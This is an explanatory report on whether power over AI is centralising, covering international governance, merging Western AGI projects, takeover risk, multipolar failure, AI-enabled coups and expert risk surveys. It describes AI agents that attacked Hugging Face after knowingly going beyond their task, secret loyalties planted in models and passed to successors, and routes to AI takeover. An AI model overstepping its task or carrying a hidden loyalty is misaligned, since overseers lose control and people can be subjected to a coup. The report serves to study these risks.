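As of October 2026, no international body can order a developer to stop training a model, inspect its computers without permission or punish it for a dangerous release. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, let alone of the international authority that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed, which would have owned all uranium.

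International AI governance so far consists mostly of forums for discussion. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence and a yearly dialogue for governments to discuss it, but neither can make binding rules. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. It is legally binding on countries that ratify it, but it excludes activities that protect national security, which are among those most likely to lead to an AI race.

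The European Union's AI Act is the nearest thing to an enforceable cross-border rule on AI. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI in the EU, and makers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A company can avoid the rules by staying out of the European market, and the EU has no authority over a model that a developer uses only in its own American laboratory.

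The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have started to talk directly about AI. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. The Chinese government's statement describes it as a dialogue on AI. The next exchange is due by November. Telling each other about accidents makes the two governments less likely to mistake one for an attack, even if they agree on nothing else. But the channel doesn't limit what either country may build, and it includes no way to check what either one reports.

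A few days later, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It is a national arrangement, but its signatories include most of the developers that have led Epoch's index.

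These talks and promises have no central authority over them. There is more coordination than there was three years earlier, but none of the new arrangements has moved a final decision about AI from a national government to a world body.

### Power that appears only in a crisis

All these measures describe more or less normal conditions. Schubert (2023), in *Crises reveal centralisation*, argues that such conditions make power look more dispersed than it is. People see companies launching products and nearly 200 countries making their own laws, and conclude that these actors are powerful. He calls this "extrapolation from normalcy". In his view, governments and powerful countries usually leave others alone because of liberal principles and respect for sovereignty, rather than because they are too weak to interfere, and they set those principles aside when they feel their security is threatened.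 His examples are governments taking control of their economies in the Second World War, the restrictions during Covid-19, and the pressure that has kept many countries from building nuclear weapons.

Power can also have effects without anyone visibly using it. A small country may never attempt something it expects a superpower to stop, which leaves no event to count.

Within countries, Covid-19 revealed power that governments already had. It is a good test of what a crisis reveals because it struck almost every country within a few months. Before 2020, few people in democracies would have said that their government could close every restaurant or tell them to stay at home. By April of that year, most governments had taken measures like these, and schools had closed for more than 1.5 billion children and students.

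In the United States, however, state governors rather than the national government issued the stay-at-home orders. President Trump claimed on 13 April that he had total authority to reopen the country, but within days he left the decision to the governors. The constitutional division of power held under pressure, which is what one would expect from an index of regional authority but not from Schubert's argument.

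The pandemic revealed very little central power between countries. The World Health Organization advised against closing borders to travellers from affected countries, but governments closed them anyway. It could not enter China to investigate the origin of the virus until the Chinese government agreed, and the United States could not force China to let it in. Rich countries secured the first vaccines by paying for them, which gave them an advantage but no authority over other countries. Schubert's argument therefore fit most individual countries well but the world as a whole poorly.

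Schubert expected the American government to act if it came to see AI as a threat to its security. He conceded that companies would anticipate this and try to keep the government satisfied. The White House accord might be an example, with companies accepting mild promises to avoid harsher rules. It might equally show that the government is unwilling to restrain them. We can't tell which from the text of a voluntary agreement, or from the lack of firmer action after the break-ins of 2026. A government that does nothing may not feel threatened enough yet, so Schubert's argument is hard to refute before a crisis.

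Five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, and all of them are subject to American law. They normally compete with one another and serve many customers, but in an emergency the US government could give them all the same order. That order would reach more of the world's AI than any international body can today, and it might stop a misaligned AI running in the companies' data centres. However, a president whom courts and legislators could no longer restrain could use the same power to take the computers for himself.

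### The trends side by side

| Domain | Measure and period | What it tracks | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economies | Share of US corporate assets held by the top 0.1%, early 1930s–2018 | Concentration of production, a rough guide to infrastructure | More centralised | High for production, low for market power |
| Economies | US and Chinese shares of world output, 1960–2024 | Resources that could support control | From one leader towards two | Medium |
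| AI | TSMC's share of contract chip making, 2021–26 | Infrastructure | More centralised | High |
| AI | Computing power owned by five US companies, 2024–25 | Infrastructure | More centralised | Medium |
| AI | Changes of leader on Epoch's index, 2023–26 | Control of the most capable models | Less centralised since 2024, but only among US developers | Medium |
| AI | Delay before open-weight models catch up, October 2025 to mid-2026 | Access to capable models | Short, and slightly longer than before | Low |
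| Government | Independent political communities, 1000 BC to today | Control | More centralised | High for direction, low for any date of unification |
| Government | Independent states since 1945 | Control | Less centralised, with little change since 2011 | High |
| Government | Regional Authority Index, 1950–2006 | Control within countries | Less centralised | Medium |
| Government | V-Dem's ratings of democracy, to 2024 | Control by national leaders | More centralised | Medium |
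| Government | International bodies with binding power over AI developers, to October 2026 | Control at world level | More talks, but almost no authority | High |

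## Scenario studies and expert estimates

The leading AI companies compete, but nearly all are subject to American law, so the US government could probably merge them into a single project. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), examines whether that would be wise in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper uses "centralising" to mean merging the projects or closing all but the leading one.

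### One project or several

A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it could spend longer on safety. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might still race one another, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Companies also compete to look responsible by publishing safety research, examining each other's models and, where customers can tell the difference, trying to sell safer products.

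The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power might put the United States further ahead, and a country that is a year ahead can spend much of that year on safety and still finish first. But the Chinese government might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause, even with a large lead.

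Forethought is more confident that merging would concentrate power. Competing companies sell good models because their customers would otherwise go elsewhere, whereas a lone project could keep its best model for itself. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice misconduct or discover that somebody had trained the model to be secretly loyal to him. The project would also be closer to the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to several.

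The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought thinks such limits would be less reliable than competition, because a government can change its own rules, while a company can't ignore its competitors and stay in business.

Several companies also give a thief several targets, and the thief needs to succeed only once. A single project would need only one set of defences and could have the government's best protection. But it would attract more determined attackers, perhaps before its defences were ready, and in a very large project every extra building and employee gives them another way in. The government could instead demand strong security from several companies. Forethought concludes that merging would do more to protect the model from less capable thieves than from China,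 which has the resources for a serious attempt and would have an even stronger motive after a merger.

The paper's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging the projects is probably bad because it would concentrate power. It argues that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One version it favours is a central project that only trains a basic model and tests its safety, then shares models nearly as good as its best with private companies to develop and sell. This would disperse control over the products, but the products would be highly uniform. Another version keeps several projects and centralises only one decision, by requiring them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable AI.

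Forethought also rejects the claim that a single project is inevitable. If one company pulled ahead, the government could make it sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. These sales would limit its lead, but each competitor that bought weights could also misuse or lose them.

### If an AI takeover is likely

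Concentration of power in human hands is a danger only if people stay in charge of AI. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimate, but it has not modelled how this risk trades off against concentrated power. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is much more worried. Formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, he thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will do better, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

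A made-up example shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose that, if no AI takes over, the chance that a few people seize control is 20% with several projects and 30% with one. Suppose also that merging the projects reduces the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter.

| Chance of AI takeover with several projects | Chance of either disaster with several projects | Chance of either disaster with one project |
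|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 35% |
| 50% | 60% | 56% |

In this example, merging becomes the safer choice once the chance of an AI takeover exceeds about 36%. If that chance is only 10%, merging is worse even if it prevents AI takeovers completely, because the 30% chance that a few people seize control after a merger exceeds the 28% total risk without one. Someone who shares Christiano's fears could therefore accept everything Forethought says about power and still want a merger. The example treats the two disasters as equally bad, so anyone who agrees with Seth Herd that a secure human ruler would probably be kind has a stronger reason to favour merging.

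Much also depends on whether merging projects would make a takeover less likely. Forethought doubts that it would help much, since China would probably speed up. If merging made no difference to the chance of a takeover, several projects would be safer than one, however great the danger from AI. But merging could help even if nobody is racing, because each project that trains its own superintelligence is another chance to produce a misaligned one, as in the hundred-unit example.

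### Disasters that nobody plans

Having several projects would not prevent every catastrophe, even if no single AI or person became dominant. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described one possibility in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and the managers find that it can do most of their work. Companies that let it run more of the business grow faster, so others copy them, until software makes even the senior decisions. The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they all work at the same speed. Mines, factories, power stations and transport firms eventually supply each other in what Critch calls a "production web", which needs human workers and customers less and less.

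Regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing, and many people hesitate to interfere because the boom is making them rich. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

None of the companies in the production web sets out to kill anyone, and closing one would achieve little because its competitors would take over its business. Unlike a coup, the web has no leaders who could be arrested. Critch argues that such a process can continue whoever carries it out.

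The weakest step is the owners' failure to act, since they need oxygen too. If each company's AI did what its owners really wanted, it would warn them, and they could agree to stop. So the story requires either that the AIs no longer serve their owners or that the owners cannot reach an agreement and enforce it in time. The slow response to climate change shows that people can understand a shared danger for decades and still contribute to it. However, climate change has been gradual and harms some countries much more than others, whereas running out of oxygen would threaten everyone.

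Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of argument to governments and culture. They think economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they needed people to function. If AI becomes a more competitive worker, decision-maker, artist and even companion, organisations will come under pressure to involve people less, and those that resist will lose out to the rest. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. People might still vote and shop, but their choices would have less and less effect.

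People could try to use their influence in one area to defend their position in another, for example by voting for laws that protect human jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they get the laws they want, they make more money and can lobby more. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control in this way without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI seeking power.

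Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments need little tax from their citizens, and many of them are autocratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions can survive this change in a government's income. Norway's government still needs people to work in its hospitals, police and army, though, and Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a world in which governments would not.

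A world authority could in principle stop both processes by forbidding anyone to replace people to gain an advantage. The authority itself would have to remain under human influence, which would be hard if it too did not need human officials and soldiers. A binding agreement among independent states would have the same effect, but each state would have to be confident that the others were not secretly automating.

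### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) also starts from AI's ability to replace people, but focuses on the danger that a few people could use it to seize power. Seizing power has so far required soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and many attempts have failed because those people refused, but AI systems that replaced them might obey.

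Davidson and colleagues describe three conditions that make a coup easier. The heads of a government or company could make its AI workforce loyal to them personally. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people could have sole access to AI with abilities that would help in a coup, such as planning or hacking.

These conditions can form a chain. A company gets well ahead, and its AI does most of the research on the next model. A few executives control that AI and use it to put a hidden loyalty into the new model, which passes the loyalty on when it helps to train its successors. The army later buys military systems based on one of these models, and the army's tests do not find the loyalty. When the executives order a coup, the systems obey, and nobody else has enough force to resist. Davidson and colleagues also consider how AI could be used in more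 conventional coups and in the gradual erosion of democracy.

Davidson and colleagues recommend setting rules on the legitimate use of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving several parties enough access to AI that they can prevent a coup. The last recommendation would decentralise control. But dividing control between an army, a police force and a parliament would help little if all three used models with the same hidden loyalty, because whoever planted it would control all the models.

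AI appeals to dictators already in power because it could solve an old problem with subordinates. Gunitsky (2026) describes this problem in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, which summarises an article he wrote with Bruce Schneier. Dictators need police, censors and generals, any of whom may steal, lie or plot, and the most able are the most dangerous. Dictators therefore often choose loyal but incompetent people, and govern badly as a result. AI could monitor subordinates, for example by noticing when an official starts spending more or meeting different people, or it could replace them.

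But a dictator who replaces his generals with AI has to trust whoever builds and maintains it, and they could make it secretly loyal to themselves. He also has to trust the AI itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 knowingly went beyond their task, and a dictator's own agents might be no more obedient.

A coup of this kind may be hard to tell from an AI takeover while it is happening. The notes to *New 80k problem profile*, a post about 80,000 Hours' guide to extreme power concentration, record a complaint that most takeovers would involve both people and AIs seeking power, and a view that it matters little who wins because most of the value of the future is lost either way. The distinction still matters for prevention, because making AI more obedient reduces the danger of an AI takeover but removes one of the obstacles to a coup.

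### Control over computing power

One way to prevent some of these disasters is to control the chips that AI runs on. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain that chips are a convenient point of control because inspectors can detect large data centres, chips are easy to count, governments can block access to them, and only a few companies make them. Control over computing power could help governments see who is training large models, direct resources towards beneficial uses and enforce rules.

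The same paper warns that poorly designed controls could harm privacy, damage the economy and centralise power. An authority that can stop dangerous training runs can also stop a political opponent's harmless one, or deny computing power to journalists who use AI to investigate it. The concentration of chips makes control practical but also easier to abuse, since the American government could reach most of the world's AI computing power through five companies.

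Sastry, Heim and colleagues therefore recommend leaving small-scale AI and other ordinary computing alone, protecting privacy, reviewing the controls regularly and setting legal limits on their use. They also discuss letting several parties share control over the riskiest training runs. This would involve the same trade-off as Buterin's three signatures, because any one party could block a harmless run as well as a dangerous one.

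### What the numbers refer to

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November post for Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The estimate combines gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings, and its range is wide.

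Heads of government account for most of the 23%. nonplus considers two routes the most likely: an autocracy could get ahead of democratic countries in AI, or the leader of a democracy could team up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. nonplus gives a low figure for these mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in.

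On that reasoning, the 8% should rise if a company could hide its best models' capabilities, or if those models could defeat government attempts to stop it. The risk from democratic leaders should fall if courts and legislatures could inspect what a government was doing with an AI company. Merging the Western projects would increase that risk, because a leader would need only one partner, but it might reduce the risk from an autocracy if it helped the democracies stay ahead. A pause by the democracies alone would increase the risk from an autocracy, so a measure against misaligned AI could make human dictatorship more likely.

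The 23% covers only futures in which people control AI, so it is not directly comparable with an estimate of AI takeover. Suppose that superintelligence is certain to arrive and that an AI takes over whenever people fail to control it. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, the overall chance that fewer than 25 people gain control is 23% of the remaining 90%, or about 21%, which is twice the chance of a takeover. If the chance of a takeover is 50%, the overall chance that so few people gain control is about 12%, less than a quarter of the chance of a takeover. Bryan Caplan's 5% is for a different outcome, a totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years.

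A larger survey covers many dangers over a shorter period. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks from AI over the following five years, each covering only the subjects they knew. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation.

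| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 | The same chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, though the top risks differed very little. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it.

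Racing ("competitive dynamics" in the survey) is the danger that people most often cite as a reason to merge AI projects. The experts thought precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from racing by more than half, but the chance of one from centralised power by only about two-fifths. This supports Forethought's view that governments could regulate racing without merging the projects. The support is weak because Saeri and colleagues defined precautions only as practical, cost-effective efforts, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

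The 18% also covers much more than a seizure of power. The survey's definition included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality, which could conceivably cause $100 billion of losses in a world with many competing companies. The survey also had no question on whether a centralised world would be safer overall than a divided one, so the experts did not have to weigh centralised power against the dangers it might prevent.

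### Whether anyone can check the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction do not come from any tested model or method, and that putting a number on a vague fear gives it false authority. They do not object to forecasting in general. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits, but no comparable record exists for calculating how often superintelligent AIs take over.

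Their criticism leaves governments with a difficulty, because deciding to ignore a risk also requires judging how likely it is. The conditional estimates still help show where people disagree. Forethought and Christiano, for example, could list the same consequences of a merger and reach opposite conclusions because they assign different initial probabilities to an AI takeover. But no calculation with those probabilities can show which of them is right.

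Waiting for the outcome will not help much in judging which forecasts were better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 23% chance that a few people take control this century and another gives 5%. If it never happens, the second forecaster will have given that outcome a probability only about 1.2 times as high as the first did (95% against 77%), which is weak evidence that the second forecast was better. If it does happen, the evidence will strongly favour the first forecaster, but the people in control may discourage discussion of the forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out a similar difficulty with forecasts that everyone will die.

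The Delphi survey is easier to test because its forecasts end in 2030. Its experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks and more than 5% to the rest. If those chances are right and precautions don't improve, on average at least two of the risks should cause a catastrophe by late 2030, counting an event under every risk it fits. If none did, the experts would probably have been too pessimistic, but this would not be conclusive because the risks may tend to occur together. Deaths and financial losses would be fairly easy to count, but people would disagree about whether damage to democracy amounted to a catastrophe.

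The experts' estimates may be too pessimistic. The experts specialise in AI risks and have no record of accurate forecasting. Some volunteered, and people who are worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people who have proved good at forecasting do.

Experts may share the same mistakes, which would limit how much a larger survey helps. The formula for correlated voters that applied to AI models also applies to people. If the correlation between the experts' errors is 0.3, a panel of 272 is equivalent to only about three independent experts. The survey reports a likely range of 12–25% for its figure of 18%, but that range reflects differences between the experts, so it would not reveal a mistake that most of them shared.

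The research on concentrated power comes from an even smaller circle. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, attributes most of it to Forethought and a few other groups. Davidson and Hadshar worked on both Forethought's analysis of a single project and the study of coups, and the 23% estimate appeared in Forethought's newsletter. Agreement among these three works is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be. All three also assume, wholly or largely, that people will be able to control AI.

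Another weakness of scenarios such as the production web is that details make them more convincing but less likely. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole chain is only 33%. The overall chance of disaster may be higher, because other chains of events may lead to the same outcome. Scenarios are more useful for finding the step that people could most easily prevent than for estimating the chance of disaster.

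The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a newer project that Harford describes, tries to make forecasts that people can check sooner. Its AI forecasters estimate the chances of losses caused by AI, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Smaller losses should happen often enough to show how accurate the forecasters are, although AI forecasters may share mistakes too.

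Accurate forecasts of small losses would make the larger forecasts more believable only if large disasters have similar causes. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where a firm can lose a million pounds to the same kind of flaw that costs a country billions. It is less plausible for a secret loyalty or a slow loss of human influence, which might cause no deaths or financial losses until it was too late to reverse them.
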